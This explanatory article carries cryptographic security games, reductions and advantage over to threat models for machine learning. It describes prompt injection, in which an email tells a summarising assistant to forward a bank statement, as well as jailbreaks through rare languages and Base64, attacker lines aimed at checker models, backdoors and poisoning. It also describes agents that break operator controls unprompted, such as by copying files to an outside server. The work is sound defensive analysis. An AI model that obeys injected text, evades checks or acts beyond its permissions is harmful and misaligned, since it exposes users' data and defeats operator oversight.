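# Formal threat models for machine learning systems: security games, leakage resistance and what carries over from cryptography

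## What is a threat model, and how does cryptography write one?

A threat model specifies what someone wants to protect, what an attacker knows and can do, and what counts as a successful attack. The same system can be secure under one threat model and insecure under another. For example, a password check that stops strangers on the internet may not stop the contractor who wrote it. Most engineers write threat models in prose, but cryptographers write them as games with exact rules, then try to prove a limit on how often any attacker can win. Threat models for machine learning systems are rarely this exact, and some cryptographers now want to find out how much of their method would carry over.

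Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, reduce a threat model to the adversary's capabilities and goal. In their opening example, from statistics, an attacker may replace a small fraction ε of the points in a data set and wants to push the computed average as far from its true value as possible. Once both parts are specified, the question of how much damage the attacker can do has a mathematical answer. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, in *Cryptography and AI*, asks separately how to measure the adversary's success. The goal alone doesn't settle this, because someone still has to decide whether moving the average by a thousandth counts as success.

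### The machine learning pipeline

To build a model, developers collect training data and run a training algorithm on it, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, a little at a time to reduce the model's errors on the examples. The weights and the architecture (the plan of which number multiplies what) together make up the model. After training, a user supplies an input and the model computes an output, which is called inference.

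An attacker can interfere at every stage. Someone who can write to the training data can poison it by altering at most εn of the n examples, and succeeds if the resulting model is much less accurate than one trained on clean data. Whoever runs the training can tamper with the code or just with its random choices. Choi and Wu remark that changing the order in which the algorithm processes the data may be enough to cause significant underperformance. Someone who has the finished weights can edit them. An attacker who changes nothing before deployment can still search for an adversarial example, an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that the model gets wrong.

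Those attackers all want to make the model misbehave. Others only want to extract something from it, such as a record from the training data or a copy of the weights. In both cases, how much the attacker can see matters a great deal. A customer of a paid service has black-box access, which means they can only send queries and read the answers. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights has white-box access and can see its weights and architecture.

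### How cryptographers came to define security

For a long time, designers published their ciphers, other people attacked them, and the ciphers that went unbroken for long enough came to be trusted and widely used. In *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, Shafi Goldwasser remembers the Crypto 81 conference as exciting and informal, and cryptography at the time as more an art than a science.

The claim "no attack is known" doesn't specify what would count as an attack. UT Austin's teaching slides show why the obvious definitions of security are too weak. It isn't enough that nobody can recover the key, because an attacker might find a way to read messages without it. It also isn't enough that nobody can recover the whole message, because an attacker might still learn part of it. A cipher that scrambled a whole medical letter except for the word "positive" would meet that second definition.

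Claude Shannon gave an exact definition in 1949. As Moraitaki and Pulling (2026), in *Crypto Basics 1*, set it out, a cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext (the encrypted message) changes nothing about how likely each possible message is:

Pr[message = m] = Pr[message = m, given ciphertext c], for every m and every c.

The one-time pad meets this standard. Sender and receiver share a random string of bits, the key, which is as long as the message. The sender combines the two by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which flips a message bit wherever the key has a 1. With key 10111 and message 00011, the ciphertext is 10100. Exactly one key turns a given message into a given ciphertext, and all keys are equally likely, so seeing the ciphertext does not make any message more or less likely. Each key can be used only once, because anyone who sees two ciphertexts made with the same key can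 combine them by exclusive-or, which cancels the key and leaves the exclusive-or of the two messages.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker with unlimited time can decrypt a ciphertext under every key and rule out any message that doesn't appear. At least one won't appear, because each key yields only one message. This violates perfect secrecy, which requires that the ciphertext reveal nothing about the message.

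The proof that a short key cannot give perfect secrecy is useful to designers. An impossibility proof covers a particular definition, adversary and set of assumptions, so designers know they have to change at least one of these and can stop patching. Moraitaki and Pulling describe modern cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman began and Goldwasser and Silvio Micali made formal, as changing all three at once. The adversary can now run only efficient algorithms. Encryptions of different messages need only look alike to such an adversary, whereas Shannon required them to have exactly the same distribution. The proofs assume that certain computations are hard.

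This led to a method that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan teach in MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026). Cryptographers define the task, model the adversary, and define what it means for a solution to be secure. Only then do they build a solution and prove that it meets the definition under a stated assumption. The assumption is usually computational hardness, but it can also be that not all the participants collude or that a piece of hardware is trustworthy. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose applying the same steps to machine learning, preparing for the worst strategy an attacker could choose and limiting only the attacker's computing time. If no solution can exist, they want to prove that too.

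Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in the 19th century, holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key (and, in the modern version, the random choices that honest users make). This is practical because a user can replace a stolen key quickly, whereas replacing a stolen design means starting again. Moraitaki and Pulling see a natural analogue in machine learning, which is that a model's robustness should not depend on keeping its architecture or training procedure secret, though people disagree about how far the analogy holds.

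### The encryption game

A security game is a written random experiment between a challenger, who runs the system, and an adversary, who tries to meet a stated winning condition. The standard game for encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. *Private-Key Cryptography* (Garg, 2026) gives the following version.

1. The challenger picks a random key k and flips a fair coin b, which comes up 0 or 1. Both stay secret.
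2. The adversary sends the challenger any messages it likes and receives their encryptions under k.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger encrypts m₀ if the coin came up 0 and m₁ if it came up 1, and sends back the result, c*.
5. The adversary may request more encryptions, including those of m₀ and m₁ themselves.
6. The adversary outputs a guess b′, and wins if b′ = b.

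The adversary chooses both messages because the designer cannot know what a real attacker already knows, and security for the worst pair of messages implies security for every other pair. Letting the adversary choose also closes the gap in the informal definitions. If a ciphertext revealed anything about its message, such as whether a salary is above 50,000, the adversary could submit one message with a high salary and one with a low salary, then tell from the ciphertext which one the coin had selected. The messages must be equally long because ciphertexts usually reveal length, and the adversary could otherwise win by comparing lengths.

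The encryption service in lines 2 and 5 is an oracle, which means the adversary can submit queries and see the answers without seeing how the challenger computes them. Garg gives an example of why the oracle belongs there. The example scheme adds a random string x to the key of a secure cipher. It encrypts as before and appends x to every ciphertext, except that the encryption of the message x is just x. If the two messages are chosen before the challenger draws the key, this scheme is safe, since there is almost no chance that either message equals x. With an oracle, the adversary can break it by requesting one encryption, reading x off the end, submitting x as m₀, and checking whether the ciphertext it gets back is x alone.

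A stricter game, which MIT's *Symmetric Encryption* (2026) describes as the gold standard, also lets the adversary have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted. Garg's rules for this game forbid only the decryption of the challenge ciphertext, c*.

Now suppose the cipher is deterministic, so that the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The adversary asks the oracle for the encryption of m₀ and gets c. It then submits m₀ and m₁, and guesses 0 if c* equals c and 1 otherwise. It is always right, because if m₁ also encrypted to c, decryption would be ambiguous. The attack works on any deterministic cipher, whatever its key length. In a hospital database encrypted this way, patients with the same diagnosis have the same entry in the diagnosis column, so anyone who sees the column can count them. Kalai (2025), in *CPA Secure Encryption and Pseudo Random Functions*, concludes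 that encryption must either use fresh randomness each time or keep a record of what it has already used.

### Measuring the adversary's success

An adversary that ignores everything and flips its own coin wins half the time, so a success rate of 50% is worth nothing. Advantage is how much better the adversary does than someone without access to the system. With a fair coin to guess, Purdue University's course notes write it as

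advantage = 2 × Pr[adversary wins] − 1.

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, an adversary that wins 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02, and the attack on deterministic ciphers has an advantage of 1. Garg measures the distance from one half without doubling it, so those figures are half as large. Advantage should be read together with the adversary's running time and number of oracle queries, as the cryptographer Mihir Bellare does, because an adversary with enough time can break nearly any scheme. One explicit attack with high advantage and modest resources is enough to show that a scheme is insecure, but a claim of security has to cover every adversary with practical resources, including those nobody has thought of.

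Theorists define how small the advantage must be in terms of a security parameter n, such as the key length. When the designer raises n, attacks get harder much faster than honest use does. Each extra bit of key doubles the work of trying all the keys but adds very little work for the honest user. An efficient adversary may make random choices, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. The definition only describes what happens as n grows, so an engineer cannot use it alone to choose a key length.

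The same idea works outside encryption. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell their outputs apart noticeably better than by guessing. Formally, for every efficient test D, the probability that D outputs 1 differs by at most a negligible amount between a sample from one source and a sample from the other. A designer can then swap one source for the other inside any efficient program without noticeably changing its results, because a program that behaved noticeably differently would itself be a test that tells them apart.

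### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers must then show that a cipher keeps every efficient adversary's advantage negligible. They cannot check the adversaries one by one, so they use a reduction, which is a proof that any attack on the cipher can be turned into an attack on something else. If that other thing is secure, the cipher is too.

Kalai's example builds encryption from a pseudorandom function F. F is easy to compute with the key k, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a truly random function by querying it. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a fresh random string r and sends (r, F(k, r) ⊕ m). The receiver, who knows k, recomputes F(k, r) and XORs it with the second part to recover m.

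Suppose an adversary A wins the encryption game with probability ½ + ε. We can use A to build a second algorithm, B, which must determine whether its oracle is F with a secret key or a truly random function. B acts as A's challenger. Whenever A requests an encryption, B picks a random r, queries its oracle at r, and combines the output with the message. For the challenge, B flips its own coin and encrypts in the same way. If A guesses the coin correctly, B declares its oracle pseudorandom. Otherwise, B declares it random.

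If the oracle is F, A is playing the real game and guesses correctly with probability ½ + ε. If the oracle is random, the challenge message is encrypted with a fresh one-time pad and A can only guess, unless the challenge reuses an r from one of the q earlier queries. For n-bit strings, the probability of reuse is at most q/2ⁿ, so B distinguishes the two cases with an advantage of at least ε − q/2ⁿ. With 2⁴⁰ queries (about a trillion) and 128-bit strings, q/2ⁿ is 2⁻⁸⁸, and B is practically as good at breaking F as A is at breaking the cipher. So if F is secure, ε must be negligible.

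B does not depend on how A works internally, so the argument covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This makes it much stronger than the observation that no attack is known.

The pseudorandom function can be built from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes is a candidate, since undoing it is as hard as factoring the product. MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026) goes through the chain of reductions showing that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Each reduction loses some security, and the security parameter may have to grow considerably to compensate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and such a proof would also resolve a major open problem by showing that P ≠ NP.

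Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this arrangement win-win: either the scheme is secure, or somebody has broken the assumption and learned something new about mathematics. They quote Micali: "Either way, science wins." But if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, the reduction no longer protects people who have deployed the scheme, even though it is still a correct theorem. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

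Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the same week a research version of Anthropic's Claude model found a new quantum attack on two of the newer standards, which rely on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level, so it is not a threat today, and three companion papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The panel still advised organisations to combine schemes built on different mathematical foundations, so that one failed assumption would not expose everything.

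## How is a failure turned into a threat model?

People who secure machine learning systems usually begin with a list of things that have gone wrong or might go wrong, rather than with a security game. Most published threat models for machine learning are lists of this kind. Turning an item into a game requires several decisions that the list leaves open.

### Lists of failures

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) gave an early list in *SoK*. They followed the data from the sensor that collects it, through the model, to the action taken on the output, and marked where an attacker could interfere. They then sorted attacks by the three classic concerns of computer security. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or its training data, an attack on integrity produces outputs of the attacker's choosing, and an attack on availability keeps users from getting meaningful outputs. They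 also compared attackers by strength. If a company uses a model to detect intruders on its network, an insider who has the model is strictly stronger than an eavesdropper who can only watch the traffic.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide for security reviews at Microsoft. Much of it is questions, such as how a team would know that someone had tampered with its data. The rest is a catalogue of threats with severity ratings. For example, it rates an attack that makes the model give one particular wrong label "critical" and an attack that makes it give any wrong label "important". Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) extended this work to agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email client. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*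 (2026) added seven failure modes after a year in which the company's testers attacked deployed agents. In one, the attacker plants data early in a long session to bias the agent's later steps, and no single step sets off an alarm.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has a more systematic list. It classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Against a generative model, an attacker may control training data, control the model's weights, send queries, or control resources the model will read, such as web pages. The report adds a fourth goal, misuse, to the three classic ones. In misuse, the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner put on the model. A draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026), open for comment until December 18, classifies attacks along the same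 lines. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents, with a new index of attacks on them.

These lists record what attackers do well and are quick to extend, but an entry can leave out details that a test needs. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues specify the capability this needs, which is control of a resource. They file the attack under availability, integrity and privacy, because the attacker may want to disable the system, mislead its user or steal data. The entry doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets, which outputs count as a success, or how often the model would produce such an output without an attack, so two teams could test the same product against it and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Microsoft's testers likewise report that they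 got past human approval steps "at very high frequency", but the summary of their findings gives no rate.

Microsoft tells builders to ask whether each failure mode can occur in their system and under what conditions. To define a security game, they have to write those conditions down.

### From an entry to a game

One attack that Marshall and colleagues list makes a spam filter classify legitimate email as spam. Suppose a shop wants a rival's newsletter to land in spam folders, and the filter retrains on users' reports. Six decisions turn this scenario into a threat model that a defender can test.

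1. **The asset.** The defender wants legitimate mail to reach the inbox. If the defender wanted to keep the filter's weights secret, that would need a separate game.
2. **The attacker's access.** The shop can open email accounts and report the newsletter as spam. It cannot edit the filter's code.
3. **Knowledge and budget.** The shop may or may not know how the filter weighs reports. It may have ten accounts or ten thousand.
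4. **The winning condition.** The shop wins if the filter sends the next newsletter to the spam folder of a randomly chosen user.
5. **The baseline success rate.** If the filter already misfiles 3% of these newsletters, a shop that achieves 3% has achieved nothing.
6. **The trivial wins to exclude.** The newsletter will of course go to spam in the shop's own accounts, because those accounts asked for it. The random user must be someone who never reported it.

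The defender can now claim that a shop with 100 accounts and full knowledge of the filter cannot raise the misfiling rate by more than two percentage points. This claim may be false, but unlike a severity rating of "critical", it could be refuted by one experiment.

The third decision is how much the attacker knows. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests assuming an informed attacker. This decision is the easiest to get wrong, because a defender may be tempted to assume an ignorant one. Vassilev and colleagues similarly justify studying white-box attacks, which make very strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, because they test a system against the worst case.

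### One game for many attacks

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a single game with switches. This is faster than writing a new game for every entry, and it makes the results easier to compare. The game covers any system that learns a model from data, then computes a result from that model, a prompt and a context. The prompt is what the user submits, and the context is what the application adds, such as the developer's standing instructions or the output of a tool.

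The switches, or flags, specify what the adversary can do. `see_model` lets it look at the model, `inject_learn` lets it replace training data, `inject_infer` lets it choose the context when the model is in use, and `black_box` lets it query the finished model as an oracle. `see_model` and `inject_learn` are set separately for each round of learning, so the game can describe an adversary who tampers with the final fine-tuning data but not with the initial training.

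The game runs as follows.

1. The challenger starts with an empty model. In each learning round, it draws a body of training data from a very large set of everything that exists to be learned, which Villa and colleagues call the source.
2. The adversary proposes replacement data for the round, after looking at the current model if `see_model` allows it. The challenger uses the replacement only if `inject_learn` is on for that round. It then trains the model.
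3. After the last round, the adversary receives the finished model if `see_model` is on for that round, and query access if `black_box` is on.
4. The adversary submits a prompt and a context. If `inject_infer` is off, the challenger discards the context and leaves it empty.
5. The challenger runs the model and obtains a result.
6. If the result is acceptable for that prompt and context, the adversary loses.
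7. If the result is unacceptable but the win was trivial, the adversary also loses. Otherwise it wins.

The acceptance predicate, φ, which decides line 6, is a yes-or-no test of whether an output is acceptable for a given prompt and context. The designer can require an output to meet several conditions at once, such as being helpful and harmless. Villa and colleagues use φ to fit all three classic concerns into one game. An output fails φ if it reveals a user's private data or if it is useless. They treat the secrecy of training data separately, arguing that strict secrecy conflicts with usefulness. They also state that φ cannot be implemented as a program, so in practice human judges or another model must approximate it.

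A second predicate, ψ, decides line 7. In the paper's example, an adversary who controls every round of training teaches the model that elephants can fly, then asks whether they can. The wrong answer shows only that the model learns from its data, so ψ excludes it. If the adversary leaves the training data alone, there is nothing to exclude and ψ never applies.

When the adversary does change the data, ψ matters a great deal, and Villa and colleagues leave its exact form to the user of the game. Their backdoor example shows how delicate the choice is. An attacker hides bomb-making instructions in web pages with a recipe for a Swiss dish, and later asks the trained model for the recipe. Like the elephant attacker, this one plants a text and asks for it back, but a defender would clearly want to count this as an attack. The obvious difference is that the recipe attacker controls only a few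 pages, whereas the elephant attacker controls every round, so a sensible ψ would have to depend on how much of the data changed.

The flags leave out some attackers too. With `inject_learn` on, the adversary may replace a round's entire training set, whereas Choi and Wu's poisoner could change only a small fraction of it. No flag covers someone who edits the finished weights. Villa and colleagues also leave out gray-box attackers, who know part of the system. Those attackers are common in practice. Microsoft's testers often got an agent to reveal its tool names or the structure of its instructions just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on such details.

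### Completeness and advantage

Blind guessing wins the encryption game half the time, which provides a baseline. A language model has no such natural baseline, since it sometimes gives bad answers to honest users. Villa and colleagues therefore define completeness first. A system is p-complete if, for every efficient algorithm B that reads the source and writes a prompt and a context, the trained model's result is acceptable with probability at least p. B cannot see or query the trained model or touch the training data.

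The adversary's advantage is then

advantage = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p).

A system is ε-secure for a given set of flags and a given ψ if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

Villa and colleagues' definition of completeness covers *every* efficient B, including one that writes the worst prompt it can construct, although they present completeness as the case without an adversary. B can even run the training algorithm itself, build its own copy of the model, and search the copy for weaknesses. This would be very expensive for a large model, but it counts as efficient in the theoretical sense. So p is quite different from accuracy on a test set, which is an average over ordinary inputs. Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out that a classifier can score 100% on average and still be wrong on inputs that almost never occur naturally, which are the inputs an attacker will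 look for.

Taken literally, this definition makes p close to zero for a general-purpose assistant. B can request something the model cannot do, such as factoring a very large number, and the answer will count as wrong unless φ accepts "I don't know". The definition is more useful when the designer restricts the prompts to one task.

The formula also lets a vendor report a smaller advantage by quoting a lower p. A system that is 0.98-complete is also 0.90-complete, because the definition only sets a minimum. Suppose an attacker wins 12% of the time. The advantage is 0.10 if the vendor quotes p = 0.98, but 0.02 if the vendor quotes p = 0.90 for the same product and the same attack. A customer should therefore ask for the largest p that holds, or add 1 − p and ε. The sum is a limit on how often the attacker can get a bad output, which is what the customer cares about.

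### An assistant that summarises email

Villa and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an assistant whose user asks for a summary of the unread messages in an inbox. The model first turns the request into a short program, which fetches the messages. The program then calls the model again with a new prompt, "summarize what follows", and the text of the messages. The user's original request becomes the context.

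Now suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The model receives the sender's words and the instruction to summarise them in the same prompt, and may obey the sender's instruction instead. The attack happens in this second run, so the game should model that run.

| Part of the game | The email assistant |
|---|---|
| Asset | The user's mailbox, and an accurate summary of it |
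| Learning | The developer trains the model on data that the attacker has not touched |
| Access | The attacker can send one message |
| Flags | `inject_infer` only |
| Knowledge and budget | The source and the training method, but no contact with the model; any efficient amount of computing |
| Prompt | The instruction to summarise, followed by the unread messages |
| Context | The user's original request |
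| Winning condition | The output misreports a message, or does anything other than summarise |
| Baseline | 1 − p |
| Trivial wins | None, because the attacker did not touch the training data |

Two of these entries need adjustment. In the published game, the adversary writes the whole prompt and context, but a real sender controls only one message. The example works best if the challenger writes everything else, both here and in the definition of completeness. Otherwise, p would measure the assistant's worst performance on any task. `inject_infer` still has to be on, because otherwise the published rules would empty the context and delete the user's request.

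The winning condition should also not let the attacker win simply by lying. Suppose the hostile message falsely announces that a meeting has moved to Friday, and the summary reports that the sender says so. The user may turn up on the wrong day, but the assistant has still summarized the message accurately, so φ should accept the output.

Under these rules, the attacker's advantage can never exceed zero, because an attacker who cannot see or query the model is another B, and the definition of completeness already covers every B. If the assistant is 0.98-complete for this task, no sender of this kind gets a bad summary more than 2% of the time, and all of that protection comes from p. A claim that the assistant is "0-secure against injected emails" would also be true of a terrible assistant.

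An attacker can usually send more than one message, so even a 2% success rate matters. Villa and colleagues suggest measuring the effort an attack takes by the average number of attempts it needs to succeed, which is one divided by the success rate. At 2%, that is 50 emails. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

With `black_box` turned on, the sender has an account on the same assistant and can test drafts before sending one. If, after 10,000 drafts, the sender finds a message that works 60% of the time because of some quirk of this particular trained model, the advantage is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. The earlier claim about blind senders is still true, but it doesn't cover senders who can test drafts, and anyone who can open an account can do that. The developer would have to limit the number of test queries, make the model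 more robust, or withdraw the claim.

Publishing the weights turns on `see_model`, which makes `black_box` redundant because the attacker can run the model themselves. This may not add much advantage, because any weakness that a copy trained in the same way would share already lowers p. Vassilev and colleagues describe hostile strings that researchers found using one model's weights and that also worked on other models. Such strings would lower p even if no attacker had seen the model in question.

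### Safety and security

Most lists of attacks exclude accidents. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Villa and colleagues call a failure a security problem if an attacker corrupts one of the inputs to their pipeline, and a safety problem if nobody does and the harm comes from the model's own shortcomings.

They also describe a fault that can be either a safety problem or a security problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly in standard text in common languages, but the models also understand rarer languages and encodings such as Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The refusals may not carry over to these. The same gap in the same model is a safety problem when someone asks an innocent question in a rare language and gets a dangerous answer, and a security problem when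 an attacker who knows about the gap translates a harmful request into that language.

If a fault affects one ordinary prompt in a million, honest users will almost never see it, but an attacker who knows the prompt can trigger it every time. So a team should not stop investigating a safety problem just because it is rare. The distinction between safety and security may help an organisation decide who investigates, but it is a poor guide to what to measure. Villa and colleagues' own definitions make little use of it. An accidental fault that an outsider could find without the model lowers p, and a fault that takes queries to find raises ε.

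The line between safety and security is even less useful when the model itself is the adversary. Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model, so an agent that breaks its operator's rules on its own initiative would be a safety problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) puts such events in a separate category, "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any attacker told it to take, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The three agencies still recommend much of what a security team would do about an intruder: monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, keeping the evidence, and strengthening containment before resuming.

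This definition depends on the cause of the failure. If an agent copies files to an outside server, that is prompt injection if a hostile email caused it and a control incident if the agent did it unprompted. The people who first see the copied files may not know which happened.

The published game cannot properly describe the agent in the second case, because its model only answers prompts chosen by an outside adversary. The game can handle this case if the roles change, so that the agent is the adversary and the operator's permissions, sandbox and monitors are the challenger. The agent wins by taking a significant action that breaks a control and that nobody told it to take. The baseline could be how often a clumsy agent breaks the same control, and an action required by the operator's instructions would be a trivial win. Somebody would still have to define "significant", and the agencies'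 definition includes implicit policies, which are hard to write into a winning condition.

### Joining a generating model to a checking model

Many developers use a second model to check the outputs of the first. Villa and colleagues prove a theorem about this arrangement. They split the acceptance predicate into two conditions, both of which an acceptable output must meet. The generator has to produce outputs that meet one condition, and the checker has to decide whether an output meets the other. The user receives the output if the checker accepts it and an empty result if not.

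For the email assistant, the generator's condition might be that the summary is accurate, and the checker's that the output contains no instruction to a tool. Suppose the generator is p₂-complete and ε₂-secure for its condition, and the checker is p₁-complete and ε₁-secure for its own. The theorem then says that the pair is complete with

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1,

and that an attacker gets a bad output from the pair with probability at most

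(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ε₁ + ε₂.

The proof is a reduction of the kind cryptographers use for ciphers. It turns any attacker on the pair into two new attackers, one on the checker alone and one on the generator alone. The first trains a copy of the generator, runs it on a prompt and context written by the original attacker, and gives the result to the checker. The second trains a copy of the checker and shows it to the original attacker wherever that attacker expects to see the checker. If the pair fails, the generator or the checker must have failed, so the chance that the pair fails is at most the sum of the chances that each one fails.

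With a generator that is 0.99-complete and 0.02-secure, and a checker that is 0.98-complete and 0.01-secure, the pair is at least 0.97-complete and an attacker succeeds at most 6% of the time. The errors add up because each component alone enforces its own condition. The theorem therefore does not need the components to fail independently, but a strong component does not make up for a weak one. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, as people often expect, only if both checked the same thing and failed independently.

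The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the checker is secure against the same attacker and the same flags. A checker for the email assistant reads the prompt as well as the output, so it also reads the hostile message. If the checker is another language model, the sender can add a line addressed to it. If that line usually works, ε₁ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Villa and colleagues raise the same objection to Conseca, a system in which one language model writes a security policy for each task that another carries out. Conseca's guarantees assume that the policy-writing model is safe. Their theorem doesn't remove this problem, but it makes the assumption about the checker explicit. They also expect that a checker may need to be about as complex as the generator, so it is unlikely to be much easier to secure.

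It depends on the condition, though. A few lines of ordinary code can detect whether an output contains an instruction to a tool, and no email can make that check give the wrong answer. For that condition p₁ is 1 and ε₁ is 0, so the only remaining risk is that the summary is inaccurate. Splitting φ is most useful when it separates out a condition this simple.

The proof also appears to need an unstated assumption that an empty result counts as acceptable. Suppose a generator's summaries are always accurate but always include an instruction to a tool. The generator meets its own condition every time and the checker correctly rejects every output, so the theorem gives the pair a completeness of 1 even though the user never receives a summary. If φ accepts empty results, the theorem holds, but an assistant that refuses everything also counts as perfectly secure. An attacker could then send one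 hostile email every morning, and the checker would block the output each time, keeping the bank statement private but leaving the user without summaries. Under this φ, that attack on availability counts as a success for the defender.

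## Which attacks does classical cryptography already cover?

The standard security game for encryption already covers an attacker who taps the connection between a customer and a model provider, and encryption protects prompts as it does any other message. Copying a model by sending it queries resembles recovering a cipher's key from chosen queries, but no standard tool stops the copying. Prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) have no counterpart in cryptography, because the attacker wins by causing a bad output and nobody can write an exact test for one.

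| Attack | Tool or counterpart | Guarantee | Assumption | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard tools stop these* | | | | |
| Reading messages or stored files | Encryption | An outsider learns little beyond length | The cipher is secure and the key is secret | Everything, to whoever decrypts |
| Swapping or editing weights or data | Signatures | The file is what the key holder signed | Forging is hard and the key is secret | Faults that were there before signing |
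| Partners reading each other's data | Multiparty computation | Each party learns only the result | Not too many parties collude | The result; false inputs |
| A server reading a customer's input | Homomorphic encryption | The server learns nothing about the input | Usually, lattice problems are hard | The answer, and whether it is correct |
| A provider secretly using another model | Proof of inference | The answer came from the committed model | The proof system is sound | Whether that model is any good |
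| An operator spying on a running model | Trusted hardware | The chip runs the stated code in isolation | The chip and its maker are trustworthy | Side channels; bugs in the code |
| *Counterpart, but no ready defence* | | | | |
| Copying a model through queries | Key recovery by chosen queries | None in general | | The weights, or a working copy |
| Inferring training records from answers | Telling two encryptions apart | Differential privacy sets a limit, at a cost in accuracy | The developer trains as promised | Whatever the limit allows |
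| Reading weights from power use or timing | Side-channel attacks on ciphers | None in general | | Weights and inputs |
| A trainer hiding a backdoor | Subverted cryptographic software | None in general | | Any output |
| *No counterpart* | | | | |
| Adversarial examples | None | None in general | | Any decision that relies on the model |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | None | None in general | | Every tool and file the model can use |
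| Poisoning by a legitimate contributor | None | None in general | | Whatever the model learns from the data |

Standard cryptographic tools protect the messages, files and computing steps around a model. They work the same way whatever the model computes, so they carry over unchanged but don't help when the model computes the wrong thing.

### Encryption and signatures

Encryption in transit protects a prompt on its way to the provider, and encryption at rest stops a thief who steals a disk from reading the weights and data sets on it. Both are routine and add little overhead. Neither protects data while the model runs, because the provider decrypts the prompt and holds the weights in memory in readable form. An administrator of the running server can therefore read the prompts and copy the weights. An eavesdropper on the network can still see the size and timing of each message, which is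 a side channel.

A digital signature lets users detect changes to a file. The developer computes a short string from the weights and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the standard game, the adversary can request signatures on any files, and wins by producing a valid signature on a file that the challenger never signed. The game doesn't cover an attacker who replaces this month's weights with last year's, which have a known flaw but a valid signature. A download tool therefore has to check the version as well as the signature.

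Signing training data is harder, because the data usually come from somebody else. Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, give the example of Alice, who wants to contribute her health record to a company that trains a diagnostic model. She can download the record from her hospital's website and forward it, but the company cannot tell whether she has edited it. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, protects the record on its way to Alice but does not sign it, so she cannot prove to a third party that it is unaltered.

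The hospital could start signing its records, but most websites don't do this. Juels and Koushanfar favour an alternative that needs no change at the hospital. Alice logs in through an app that uses either trusted hardware or a cryptographic protocol called zkTLS, and the app produces evidence that the record came from the hospital's server. Alice can delete her name first, and the app then proves that this was the only change.

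This stops a contributor from inventing records, but the contributor can still choose which genuine records to send, and a hospital can still make mistakes.

### Computing on data that nobody else can read

Secure multiparty computation lets parties who don't trust each other compute a result from their private inputs while learning nothing else. A common method splits each input into random shares. Suppose a clinic wants the score 3x + 2y for a patient with x = 4 and y = 7, and uses two servers run by different companies. Working modulo 100, the clinic splits 4 into 61 and 43, and 7 into 12 and 95.

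- Server A receives 61 and 12, and computes 3 × 61 + 2 × 12 = 207, which is 7 modulo 100.
- Server B receives 43 and 95, and computes 3 × 43 + 2 × 95 = 319, which is 19 modulo 100.
- The clinic adds 7 and 19 to get 26, the correct score.

Each server has seen only two random numbers. But if the companies pool their shares, they recover the patient's data immediately, so the guarantee holds only if they don't collude.

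Both servers in this example know the weights, 3 and 2. If the weights are also secret, their owner splits them into shares too. The servers then have to exchange messages to multiply, because the product of two split numbers includes terms that combine one server's share with the other's. Comparing two numbers takes even more messages, and neural networks multiply and compare constantly.

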